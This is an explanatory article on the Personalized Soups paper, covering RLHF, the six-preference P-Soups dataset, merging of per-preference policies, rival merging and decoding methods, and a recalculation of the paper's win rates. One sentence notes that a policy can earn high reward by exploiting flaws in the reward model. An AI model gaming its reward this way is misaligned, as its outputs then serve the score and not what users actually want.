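# Personalized Soups (P-Soups): training and testing language models on conflicting user preferences

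## The problem of conflicting preferences and the data built to study it

*Personalized Soups*, by Joel Jang, Seungone Kim and seven colleagues, is a machine-learning paper on how one language model can serve users with conflicting preferences. For example, one user might want an explanation that a child could follow, while another wants a PhD-level answer to the same question. The researchers came from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI, the South Korean university KAIST and UC San Diego. They posted the paper in October 2023 and presented it the following year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

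The paper provides a set of opposed preferences with labelled data, a training method, and a way to judge answers on several preferences at once. The method trains one model per preference, then averages the weights of the models that match a given user's preferences. It takes its name from "soup", researchers' term for a model averaged from several others. "P-Soups" is now short for both the method and the dataset.

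### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

A language model first learns only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then text about Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the techniques used to turn such a model into an assistant, and its basic version has three steps.

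Developers begin by fine-tuning the model on sample questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of extending it.

Next they collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt and an annotator marks the better one. From many thousands of these choices the developers train a reward model, which reads a single answer and gives it a score. The annotators never hand out scores themselves, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, set out the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

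P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the chance that an annotator picks the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

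The last step trains the language model itself, which researchers at this stage call the policy, meaning a rule for producing answers. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Jang and colleagues use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Developers usually also penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard for a high score can produce answers people don't want. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write the goal as the average reward minus β times the policy's distance from the starting model. A smaller β lets the policy move further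 from that model to increase its reward.

Jang and colleagues train both reward models and policies with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) because adjusting all seven billion weights of even a small model takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The network computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

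RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes its contribution as largely stylistic. It is still used, for example as the final round of reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 model, according to the company's documentation page *RLHF (Stage 3)*.

### One score for people who disagree

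The P-Soups test set includes the question "Explain sarcoidosis to me." Suppose a model gives two answers. One describes how the body's germ-fighting cells bunch up into tiny lumps, often in the lungs. The other describes a multisystem disease with non-caseating granulomas and then discusses T-cell signalling. If a ten-year-old prefers the first answer and a doctoral student in immunology prefers the second, neither is mistaken.

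If a reward model is trained on one vote from a reader who prefers the simple answer and one from a reader who prefers the technical answer, the best fit gives both answers the same score, even though each reader had a clear favourite. If seven people vote for the simple answer and three for the technical one, the best fit scores the simple answer ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, higher, which corresponds to a 70% chance of preferring it. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a flexible enough reward model reproduces the share of votes on each pair in its training data, which amounts to majority voting.

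The policy then exaggerates the majority's preference. Under the penalized goal above, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). If β = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues use in their experiments on the P-Soups data, and the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, that policy would write the simple answer about 4,800 times for every time it wrote the technical one. Actual training stops well short of this optimum but moves the policy in that direction, and three readers in ten get an answer they voted against.

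Li and colleagues also ran a controlled test of the problem. They took the ten most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. They trained a model on the pooled choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model's implicit scores ranked summaries correctly 75% of the time for the seven but only 25% of the time, worse than chance, for the three.

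Jang and colleagues make the same complaint, suggesting that a general reward may amount to a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, with a term for each quality that annotators tend to like, such as being informative or kind. This works when the qualities are compatible, but if one term rewards brevity and another rewards completeness, they conflict and the total reflects whichever is stronger. Li and colleagues grant that it is reasonable to assume people share a single preference on factual accuracy and safety, but problems arise with qualities on which people legitimately differ.

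### Six preferences and eight simulated users

To study such differences, Jang and colleagues chose three dimensions and gave each two opposed preferences, A and B.

| Dimension | Preference A | Preference B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary-school student can easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with no background missing |
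| Style | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

A simulated user holds one preference from each dimension, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, written in the order of the table: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA and BBB. An ABA user wants an answer at a child's level, in full detail and in a friendly tone, while a BAB user wants an answer for specialists that is terse and unfriendly.

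When preferences vary along three dimensions, averaging them can favour a combination that no user wants, a failure that two answers to one question do not reveal. For example, three users might prefer AAB, ABA and BAA, where each letter is a choice on one dimension. If they vote on pairs of answers that differ in one dimension at a time, A wins each vote two to one. A reward model trained on the pooled votes therefore favours AAA.

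The simulated users in the P-Soups data disagree almost completely because of how the dataset was designed, as Dong and colleagues point out, and real populations are seldom so evenly split. In this data, a majority label matches each simulated user's own choice only 51 to 59% of the time.

### From prompts to labelled comparisons

The dataset starts from 10,000 prompts in GPT4-Alpaca, an open collection of instructions. Jang and colleagues added one preference to a prompt, such as "Generate a response that can be easily understood by an elementary school student", and had the open model Tulu-30B write two answers. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose the answer that better fit the same preference and recorded its choice.

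P-Soups uses GPT-4 in place of human annotators. Researchers had done this before, notably in AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, but AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators mostly picked the answer that was better in general. In P-Soups, GPT-4 judges by one preference at a time, and both answers it compares aim at that preference. A typical comparison is between two attempts to explain something to a child.

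Jang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Tulu-7B, which a team including some of them had built earlier in 2023 by instruction-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues write that Tulu-7B also generated the answers in the dataset, but the original paper names Tulu-30B as the source, both in describing the data and in noting that one of its baselines learns from Tulu-30B's outputs. Jang and colleagues' code repository does not settle the matter, since its script for generating answers takes a Tulu checkpoint of unstated size. The original paper is the better authority, and Li and colleagues probably carried over the name of the model that was trained.

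The difference in size matters for training because the reward models were trained on answers from a 30-billion-parameter model but then had to score answers from a seven-billion-parameter one. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their set-up "off-policy", meaning that the training data did not come from the model being trained.

Ten thousand prompts under six preferences could yield 60,000 comparisons. Li and colleagues counted 53,471 in the released files after removing duplicates, ranging from 8,239 for the concise preference to 9,356 for the friendly one. *BAPO* (2024), a paper on what models forget during personalization, reports that answer lengths also vary by preference. This is expected when one preference is for brevity and another is for every piece of background, but it means a reward model could predict some of the preferred answers from length alone.

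### Teaching the reward model what a preference is

Jang and colleagues report that a reward model trained only on GPT-4's choices was less robust once PPO began, though they give no figures for the difference. The likely reason is that both answers in each pair, which they call "positive", already try to satisfy the preference. If the preference is for explanations a child can understand, the model learns to tell a good explanation for a child from a slightly better one. It isn't trained on ordinary answers that ignore the child, which an untrained policy often writes.

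So they added two more answers to each prompt, one neutral and one negative. The names suggest an answer written with no preference in view and an answer that runs against the preference, although the paper's text gives no recipe for either. Each prompt then supplied four comparisons:

- positive 1 over positive 2, or the reverse, as GPT-4 decided
- positive over neutral
- positive over negative
- neutral over negative

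The second and third comparisons use one of the two positive answers, picked at random. Only the first comparison needs a judgement from GPT-4, because the labels "neutral" and "negative" determine the order in the other three. Together, the four comparisons train the reward model to rank answers that follow the preference above neutral ones, and neutral ones above those that go against it, with a finer distinction among the answers that follow it. PPO can use this whole range, because a policy that starts out writing neutral answers scores higher as soon as it moves towards the preference, long before its answers would win a comparison between two positives.

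Jang and colleagues tried both a separate reward model for each preference and a single reward model that reads the preference as part of its input. The single model worked better for a rival method that has to average three preference scores for each answer. The researchers suspect this is because scores from separate models are hard to put on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry rule gives this some support because it constrains only the differences between scores and leaves each model's zero point arbitrary.

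### What the choice of preferences leaves out

All six preferences are about how a model answers more than about any moral or political view. The paper notes that people's preferences differ in substance as well as in taste, and cites Santurkar and colleagues, who used opinion polls to show that language models reflect the views of some demographic groups more closely than those of others. The P-Soups dataset does not test disagreements of that kind. PRISM, a dataset that Li and colleagues also use, comes closer. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held their own conversations with language models and rated the replies. One participant opened with the statement that drinking alcohol is not a sin, and a reply to that can go wrong in ways unrelated to its length or reading level.

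Some of the six preferences are also odd. Few users would ask for an unfriendly answer, and that preference seems to be included because friendliness needed an opposite. The PhD preference is similarly flawed, since a specialist wants precision and doesn't particularly care whether other people fail to understand. Clear opposites make the experiment easier to interpret, because a method that cannot separate friendly answers from unfriendly ones is unlikely to handle finer distinctions. If RLHF mostly shapes style, as Lambert holds, style is also a sensible place to start.

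Jang and colleagues stress a different limit. In what they call "declarative" personalization, they fixed the preferences beforehand so that they could measure how well each method satisfied them. In the real world, they write, "individuals may not be bound by pre-defined preferences", and what people want may change over time. They also see a benefit in having users declare what they want, because users then control both the answers they get and the personal information they reveal. Li and colleagues object that nobody can list in advance every dimension on which users differ, and that users often cannot put their own preferences fully into words. They instead infer the preferences from each person's past choices.

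## Training one model per preference and averaging the weights

Jang and colleagues treat conflicting preferences as a problem in multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a policy has several rewards to earn and their relative importance can change. The goal is a policy that maximizes

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the reward for one preference, and each w is the importance a given user places on it. If every user had the same w's, the sum would be a single reward and the method would be ordinary RLHF. In P-Soups the w's differ between users. The ABA user, who wants a detailed, friendly answer at a child's level, puts weight on three of the six preferences and none on their opposites. The formula also allows a user to put, for example, twice as much weight on simplicity as on friendliness, but Jang and colleagues treat each preference as either on or off.

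They compare the P-Soups method with P-MORL (prompted multi-objective reinforcement learning), which trains a single policy and states the user's preferences in the prompt.

### One user through both methods

P-MORL adds three sentences to a training prompt, one for each of the ABA user's preferences. The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it once for each preference, with that preference included in the input. PPO then updates the policy using the average of the three scores as the reward. Scores of 2.0, 0.4 and 1.2 give a reward of 1.2. Scores of 3.0, 0.6 and 0 would give the same reward, so a very high score on one preference can make up for a low score on another. The same policy trains on all eight combinations of preferences and learns to answer differently depending on the three sentences.

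P-Soups starts with six separate PPO runs from the same model, Tulu-7B, each maximizing one reward. For the ABA user it takes the elementary, informative and friendly policies and combines them:

π* = w₁π₁* + w₂π₂* + … + wₙπₙ*, where the w's sum to 1

The notation is loose, because π usually stands for a policy's probabilities, while the sum here is over the network's weights. If a weight is 0.30 in the elementary policy, 0.36 in the informative one and 0.27 in the friendly one, an equal mixture sets it to 0.31. Averaging produces a single model of the usual size and takes no further training.

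Jang and colleagues don't report the values of the merging weights w. In their code repository, the example command for P-Soups lists three trained policies and no merging weights, which suggests that the policies are weighted equally. The same command includes a prompt that states all three preferences, so some of the merged model's success may come from the prompt rather than the merging.

The paper also doesn't specify how to average the LoRA adapters, the small added matrices that hold what each policy learned in training. Each policy differs from Tulu-7B by a product BA. Averaging the three products gives (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃)/3, which matches the formula. Averaging the B's and A's separately and then multiplying gives a different result, the sum of nine products divided by nine, six of which pair one policy's B with another policy's A, though those matrices were never trained together.

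Jang and colleagues include an answer that P-Soups wrote for an ABA user who asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. It describes "a long, curved, creamy yellow food that comes in bunches" and recommends eating it with honey or milk. The level and tone suit the user, but part of the text is nonsense: "What you call a Bananas end is what you call its roots?" A small model can produce garbled text after PPO without any merging, so one example doesn't show which step caused the problem.

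P-Soups takes one policy from each dimension, so it never averages the policy for children with the one for PhD students; those users get different mixtures. Preferences within a mixture can still conflict. The ABA user wants every piece of background but also wants a child to understand it, and the BAA user wants a specialist-level answer that is brief and funny.

### Whether P-Soups costs less

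Jang and colleagues argue that P-Soups scales better. They put the cost of P-MORL at O(2ⁿ), meaning that it doubles with each addition, and the cost of P-Soups at O(n), meaning that it grows in step with n, where n is the number of preferences. That count is too high for P-MORL. Six preferences would give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but the paper has only eight. The exponent should be the number of dimensions, d:

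| Two-sided dimensions (d) | Policies for P-Soups (2d) | Preference combinations (2ᵈ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |

Even with this correction, the last two columns count different things. P-Soups trains each policy in a separate run, while P-MORL trains on all its combinations in a single run, with each combination as one kind of prompt. In the main experiment, P-Soups took six PPO runs and P-MORL took one. The paper reports no training times, so it doesn't show which method used less compute.

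The claim that P-MORL's training grows exponentially also assumes that it must train on every combination, which Jang and colleagues did not test. A policy that has learned to be friendly in three combinations might well be friendly in a fourth, since the request is the same English sentence each time. Researchers could check by leaving ABA and BAB out of training and then testing the policy on them. With ten dimensions, P-MORL might need to train on as many as 1,024 combinations, but the real number could be far lower.

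P-Soups has a clearer advantage when developers add a new preference. They train one reward model and one policy for it and keep the existing policies unchanged, whereas Jang and colleagues retrained P-MORL when they added two preferences. The separate runs can also happen on different machines or in different organizations, as long as they all start from the same model.

### Why averaged weights can work

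Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights usually produces a network that works poorly. The fifth unit in one network may do what the ninetieth does in the other, so averaging position by position combines unrelated units. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes each copy's weights only slightly, and the units keep their functions.

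Suppose the starting model has weights θ₀ and training three policies from it changes those weights by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The weighted average of the policies is θ₀ + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + w₃δ₃, where the shares w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to one. When the changes are small, a network's outputs respond roughly in proportion to them, so the merged model's outputs are somewhat like a weighted average of the three policies' outputs. But an equal mixture applies each change at only a third of its strength. Unless the changes overlap, the merged model will write less simply than the elementary policy and less warmly than the friendly one.

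The idea comes from *Model Soups* (2022), in which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of models fine-tuned with different settings and improved accuracy without slowing the model down. *Rewarded Soups* (2023), by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, extended the idea to policies trained on different rewards. Jang and colleagues present P-Soups as an extension of *Rewarded Soups*, which they say mostly used reward models trained on the same data. The merging step is essentially the same in both, and the main novelty of P-Soups is applying it to conflicting preferences.

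### When the average misses the best model

P-Soups uses the same w's for a user's priorities and for the shares of each policy. This assumes that an equal mixture of weights produces the best equal mixture of rewards, which can be false even in a model with a single adjustable number, θ. Give it two rewards of the form

rᵢ = −kᵢ(θ − θᵢ)²

Reward i is highest at θᵢ, and kᵢ sets how steeply it falls on either side. Suppose θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 4, and a user weights the two rewards equally. The user's loss is then 0.5θ² + 2(θ − 1)².

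| Model | θ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on r₁ only | 0 | 2.00 |
| Trained on r₂ only | 1 | 0.50 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Best possible | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The average misses the best setting and even scores lower than the second model alone, because it doesn't account for how steep each reward is. For rewards of this kind, Xie, Zhang and colleagues show in *Merge and Guide* (2025) that the best setting is an average of θ₁ and θ₂ with shares proportional to w times k. Here the steeper reward should count four times as much, so merging with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 would reach the optimum.

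When a model has more than one adjustable number, changing the shares may not reach the best point for a user. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, gives an example with two numbers, x and y. One reward peaks at (1, 1) and the other at (3, −1), and the second is four times as steep in y as in x. The best point for a user who cares equally about both rewards is (2, −0.6), with a loss of 2.6. An equal average lands at (2, 0), with a loss of 3.5. Every mixture lies on the straight line between the two peaks, which doesn't pass through the best point, and the best mixture has a loss of about 2.86.

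Language models have billions of weights and their rewards aren't quadratic, so these examples show only that the failure is possible. How much P-Soups loses in practice depends on the actual rewards.

### Mixing the rewards before training

*Bone Soups* addresses this by training each model on a weighted sum of all the rewards, with the largest weight on a different reward for each model. With two rewards and a largest weight of 0.7, the first model maximizes 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and the second maximizes 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂. In the one-number example above, these models settle at about 0.63 and 0.90. Their average is 0.77, with a loss of 0.403, which is almost as good as the optimum.

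The method must then correct the merging shares, because each model already reflects both rewards. If a user gives r₁ 60% of the weight, the mixture uses 75% of the first model and 25% of the second, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues prove that for two quadratic rewards of different steepness, this method beats the plain average over a wide range of priorities. With a main share of 0.7, that range includes every user whose weight on r₁ is between about 0.12 and 0.88. The proof does not cover users who care almost entirely about one reward.

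Xie and colleagues tested Bone Soups on question answering, summaries of Reddit posts and a chat assistant, using LLaMA-2 7B for the last two. They measured hypervolume, the area of reward trade-offs that a method's models cover, where larger is better. On the chat assistant, Bone Soups scored 1.24 and Rewarded Soups 1.06 for helpfulness against harmlessness, and 1.24 and 1.12 for helpfulness against humour. The gap between them was widest on the Reddit summaries, at 1.12 against 0.61. Rewards-in-Context, which states the priorities in the prompt, scored higher than both on the summaries, at 1.23, but much lower on the two chat comparisons, at 0.45 and 0.66.

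Those comparisons use Rewarded Soups as the merging baseline. Xie and colleagues cite P-Soups as a method of the same type but do not run it in the main experiments. The gain over Rewarded Soups would probably also appear against P-Soups, since both methods train on one reward at a time and merge by the user's priorities, but its size on the six P-Soups preferences is unknown. The scores come from reward models and GPT-4, with no human judges.

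Blended rewards seem to help training itself. Xie and colleagues found that a policy trained on a factuality reward alone drifted quickly from its starting model, so its training had to stop early. A policy trained on a blend was steadier and scored higher even on factuality. They suggest that combining several reward models offsets the errors in each. But blending removes the independence that makes P-Soups easy to extend. If every model trains on a blend of all the rewards, a new preference changes every blend, and developers would have to retrain the whole set or accept models that were not trained on the new reward.

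### Combining outputs instead of weights

Another response is to combine the policies' predictions instead of their weights. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs all the policies side by side. At each step, it raises each policy's probability for a possible next token (a word or part of a word) to the power of that policy's w, multiplies the results, and chooses the token with the highest product.

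Multiplication suits RLHF because the best policy under the penalized goal is itself a product, proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β), where π₀ is the starting probability. For two such policies whose w's sum to one,

π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ ∝ π₀ × e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

The right-hand side is the best policy for the mixed reward, so if each policy were perfectly trained, multiplying their probabilities for whole answers would give exactly that policy. Averaging their weights doesn't guarantee this. In practice, multiplying is also approximate, because real policies are only roughly optimal and the answer is chosen one token at a time.

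A word that one policy gives a very low probability has little chance in the mixture. In the sarcoidosis example, suppose the elementary policy gives "lumps" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "granulomas" 0.01, while the informative policy gives them 0.2 and 0.5. With equal shares, the products are about 0.35 for "lumps" and 0.07 for "granulomas", so the model writes "lumps".

Shi and colleagues trained three LLaMA-2 7B policies with PPO, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the three objectives weighted equally, their method earned 12.8% more reward overall than Rewarded Soups, which merged the same policies. They class P-Soups as the same kind of method as Rewarded Soups, but they did not run this test on the six P-Soups preferences. They acknowledge that higher reward is not a complete argument for a method, because a policy can earn it by exploiting flaws in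 the reward model. The gain also looks fragile. When Xie and colleagues ran Shi and colleagues' method for *Bone Soups*, its hypervolume was higher than that of Rewarded Soups on helpfulness and harmlessness (1.08 against 1.06), but slightly lower on helpfulness and humour (1.09 against 1.12).

Combining outputs also takes more computation, because an ABA user would need to run three policies for every token, while P-Soups runs one merged model. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by sharing one base model among several adapters. However, the policies need to share only a tokenizer, the scheme for splitting text into tokens, and Shi and colleagues combined 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one. Weight averaging can't combine models of different sizes, because it needs networks of the same shape that started from the same weights.

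*Merge and Guide* combines model merging with guidance during generation. It first builds a Bone Soups model for the user's priorities. It then trains a value model for each objective, which estimates the reward the finished answer will earn for each possible next token, and merges those value models too. At each step, it multiplies the main model's probability for each token by e^(γV), where V is the merged value model's estimate and γ sets the strength of the guidance. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 0 and 1, then with γ = 1 their scores become 0.6 and about 1.09, so the second token is now more likely. Only two models have to run, however many objectives there are.

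This design depends on value models merging as well as policies do. Xie and colleagues tested whether guidance from a merged value model earned at least the weighted average of the rewards earned with the separate ones. It clearly did for helpfulness against harmlessness and against humour, but in a third comparison, on summaries, a few mixtures fell slightly short. The test is modest, since the equal average in the one-number example would pass it while still scoring lower than one of the models averaged. Their theorem on merging uses Rewarded Soups for comparison, but its analysis of plain averaging applies equally to P-Soups.

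### Learning the mixture from the user

All these methods require knowing a user's priorities in advance. *Spectral Souping*, by Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues at Google (2026), instead estimates them from the user's choices. The researchers train a set of specialized policies beforehand and combine their outputs much as Shi and colleagues do. Each time the user prefers one answer to another, the system checks how strongly each policy favours the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, and raises the shares of the policies that predicted the choice. The calculation is a logistic regression with one unknown per policy, so it takes far less data and computation than training a new model for each person.

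Chow and colleagues tested P-Soups itself and tuned its merging weights for a fair comparison. They used Gemma 3 models of up to four billion parameters on three tasks: general chat, writing prompts for an image generator, and coaching people about sleep. Each task had five simulated users who had not appeared in the policies' training. Their method, Spectral Souping, beat P-Soups on all three tasks, reaching 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of a model trained separately for each user. The paper shows the P-Soups scores only as curves. None of the tasks used the six preferences or the data from the original P-Soups paper, so the comparison tests P-Soups as a merging method but does not check the original results.

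Chow and colleagues also tested how the number of policies affected performance, starting with 30, 32 and 15 policies for the three tasks and removing them one at a time. Performance declined throughout and dropped sharply below about seven policies for chat, five for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching, where users judged the conversations on the widest range of qualities.

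## How responses were judged and what the results show

Jang and colleagues compared P-Soups with five other methods on 50 open-ended prompts written to test Koala, an academic chatbot from 2023. The prompts include a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary and a question about whether a certain crane could lift Mount Everest. All six methods use Tulu-7B.

| Method | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
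| Unmodified model | Tulu-7B answers without being told the user's preferences |
| Ordinary RLHF | A policy trained to write answers that are better in general |
| Preference prompting | Tulu-7B reads the user's preferences in the prompt, with no further training |
| Multi-task training (MT) | Tulu-7B fine-tuned on the answers GPT-4 preferred under each preference |
| P-MORL | One policy trained on all eight combinations |
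| P-Soups | A merger of the three policies that match the user |

Comparing six methods two at a time gives 15 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to all 50 prompts for each of the eight simulated users, making 6,000 comparisons in total. Twenty-four crowdworkers made 3,600 comparisons in total, 30 per user for each pairing.

GPT-4 again judged answers on one preference at a time. Its instructions included three worked examples: a tie in which neither answer showed any sign of the preference, a clear win, and a narrow win between two good answers. Crowdworkers could also choose "Tie" or "Both are bad". The researchers counted both as ties, so the results don't distinguish two bad answers from two equally good ones.

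### Turning three verdicts into one

Each simulated user has three preferences, so each pair of answers needs three verdicts. A method gets +1 for each preference on which its answer wins, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the sum is positive, the method wins the comparison. Here are four possible outcomes for the ABA user:

| Child's level | Detailed | Friendly | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
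| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | Win |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Win |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | Win |

The aggregated win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, with ties dropped. For example, in GPT-4's evaluations, P-Soups had 174 wins, 154 losses and 72 ties against P-MORL, so P-Soups' win rate was 174/328, or 53.0%.

Under this rule, a 3–0 win counts the same as a 1–0 win with two ties. For the ABA user, who wanted all three preferences met, a method could lose on detail every time and still score 100% by always winning on the other two.

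The paper also gives a "criteria-wise" breakdown, but it doesn't measure each preference separately. The figure for the elementary preference, for example, averages the aggregated win rates for the four users who hold it. A method could therefore score well by producing friendlier or more concise responses that are no easier for a child to follow.

### P-Soups against P-MORL

The top-ranked method depended on whether GPT-4 or crowdworkers judged the responses. In the paper's main tables, P-Soups has the highest average win rate with GPT-4 as judge, at 55.23%, followed by MT at 52.99% and P-MORL at 52.49%. With crowdworkers as judges, P-MORL comes first at 58.70%, followed by P-Soups at 55.29% and MT at 52.20%. In direct comparisons between P-Soups and P-MORL, excluding ties, P-Soups won 53.04% when GPT-4 judged, and P-MORL won 56.21% when crowdworkers did.

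The paper gives no error bars for these results, but its appendix lists the wins and losses needed to estimate them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a win rate p over n comparisons:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

GPT-4's count of 174 to 154 puts the winner 3.0 percentage points above an even split, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The crowdworkers' count of 86 to 67 puts the winner 6.2 points above, with a standard error of about 4.0. Both leads are smaller than two standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, gaps at least this large would appear by chance roughly 30% of the time with GPT-4 and 15% with the crowdworkers.

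The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats every comparison as independent and this test reuses each prompt for several users. A method that handles the Swiss itinerary badly for one user may well handle it badly for the others too. Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a test with the same maths questions in many languages, and found that accounting for the repetition nearly doubled the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. The crowdworkers' comparison of P-Soups and P-MORL has 153 after ties are dropped.

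The evidence that P-Soups beats the unmodified model is stronger. P-Soups won 173 to 116 with GPT-4 as the judge and 105 to 67 with the crowdworkers. Both win rates are about 60%, roughly three standard errors above an even split.

P-Soups' lead over preference prompting is less certain. It won 176 to 144 with one judge and 92 to 75 with the other, or 55% in each case. Jang and colleagues conclude that prompting can combine preferences only to a limited extent and that specific training is necessary. However, P-MORL, which also has specific training, beat prompting by only 168 to 162 when GPT-4 was the judge.

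### Recalculating the averages

The appendix counts also make it possible to recompute the averages, and the results don't all match the main tables.

| Method | GPT-4, published | GPT-4, recalculated | Humans, published | Humans, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 55.23% | 55.2% | 55.29% | 54.2% |
| MT | 52.99% | 53.6% | 52.20% | 57.5% |
| P-MORL | 52.49% | 51.8% | 58.70% | 57.2% |

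The change in the GPT-4 column comes mainly from one reversed result. MT beat P-MORL 157 to 147 in the counts, or 51.6%, but the appendix lists 48.37%, which is P-MORL's share.

The human figures differ more, and MT moves from third place to first. The main table gives P-Soups a human-judged win rate of 62.50% against one rival, but its highest win rate against any rival in the appendix counts is 61.05%. The appendix also has an internal error. For ordinary RLHF against preference prompting, the human counts for the eight users add up to 114 wins and 66 losses, but the printed total is 82 and 98. The tie counts match the printed total, so someone probably swapped wins and losses for some users. This affects the averages for those two methods but not for the three methods in the table.

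It is unclear from the published material whether the main human evaluation table or the appendix is right. The appendix is easier to trust because the wins and losses add up to the printed totals in all the other rows. No correction appears on the front page of the paper's code repository or in the online record of the workshop version.

The discrepancy matters because of the paper's claim that supervised fine-tuning, here MT, does worse than the reinforcement learning methods. Even the published GPT-4 averages put MT slightly above P-MORL. In the win counts, MT led P-MORL by ten when GPT-4 judged and trailed by one, 93 to 94, when crowdworkers did. The results therefore don't support the claim for P-MORL.

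The results give some support to the narrower claim that merging can beat multi-task training (MT). P-Soups beat MT 174 to 152 when judged by GPT-4 and 78 to 65 when judged by the crowdworkers, though each lead is only a little over one standard error.

The comparison with MT was also uneven in other ways. MT had the advantage of imitating answers written by the larger Tulu-30B. But the researchers chose which version of each reinforcement learning policy to keep by its average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for the final test. The example commands that Jang and colleagues published evaluate RLHF, P-MORL and P-Soups on those prompts every ten steps, but train MT for a fixed 1,000 steps without evaluating it on them. This gives P-Soups and P-MORL an advantage over MT, though it may be small because the versions were chosen by reward and not by the judges' verdicts.

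### Which users gained

The counts also show how the results differ by the level of expertise users want, which the averages don't show. The table below gives each method's win rate over the unmodified model separately for the four users who want a child's level and the four who want a PhD level.

| Method | Child's level, GPT-4 | PhD level, GPT-4 | Child's level, humans | PhD level, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
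| P-Soups | 66% | 53% | 70% | 52% |
| MT | 63% | 51% | 74% | 60% |
| P-MORL | 59% | 47% | 70% | 48% |

Almost all of P-Soups' advantage over the unmodified model comes from users who want simple answers. For users who want expert answers, P-Soups won only narrowly, 73 to 64 when GPT-4 judged and 43 to 40 when the crowdworkers judged. P-MORL did slightly worse than the unmodified model for these users.

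One possible explanation is that Tulu-7B can learn to simplify its writing, but training on preferences can't supply specialist knowledge that a seven-billion-parameter model lacks. The unmodified model may also already write at an adult level, which would leave less room for improvement.

Expert answers also account for much of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers about P-Soups and P-MORL. The two judges agreed on which method was ahead for six of the eight users, all except BAA and BAB, who both want concise expert answers. Across those two users, GPT-4 favoured P-Soups 45 to 29, while the crowdworkers favoured P-MORL 24 to 14. For the other six users, GPT-4 favoured P-Soups by only 129 to 125. Crowdworkers may have trouble recognizing a PhD-level answer outside their own field, or GPT-4 may be too ready to reward jargon. The numbers are also small, so chance may have played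 a part.

### General helpfulness and two new styles

A model that adapts to one user's tastes might become worse by ordinary standards. To test this, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which answers were better in general, without mentioning the user's preferences. Ordinary RLHF did best, as expected, since it was the only method trained for that goal. MT, P-MORL and P-Soups scored close to the unmodified model, while preference prompting did much worse.

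GPT-4 rated prompting about as highly as P-MORL on the users' own preferences, but prompting lost more general quality. That difference is a better argument for training than the personalized win rates are. Some loss is probably unavoidable, because an answer written to be unfriendly, or to be clear only to specialists, should lose when judged on general appeal. The test doesn't separate that expected loss from real damage to the model.

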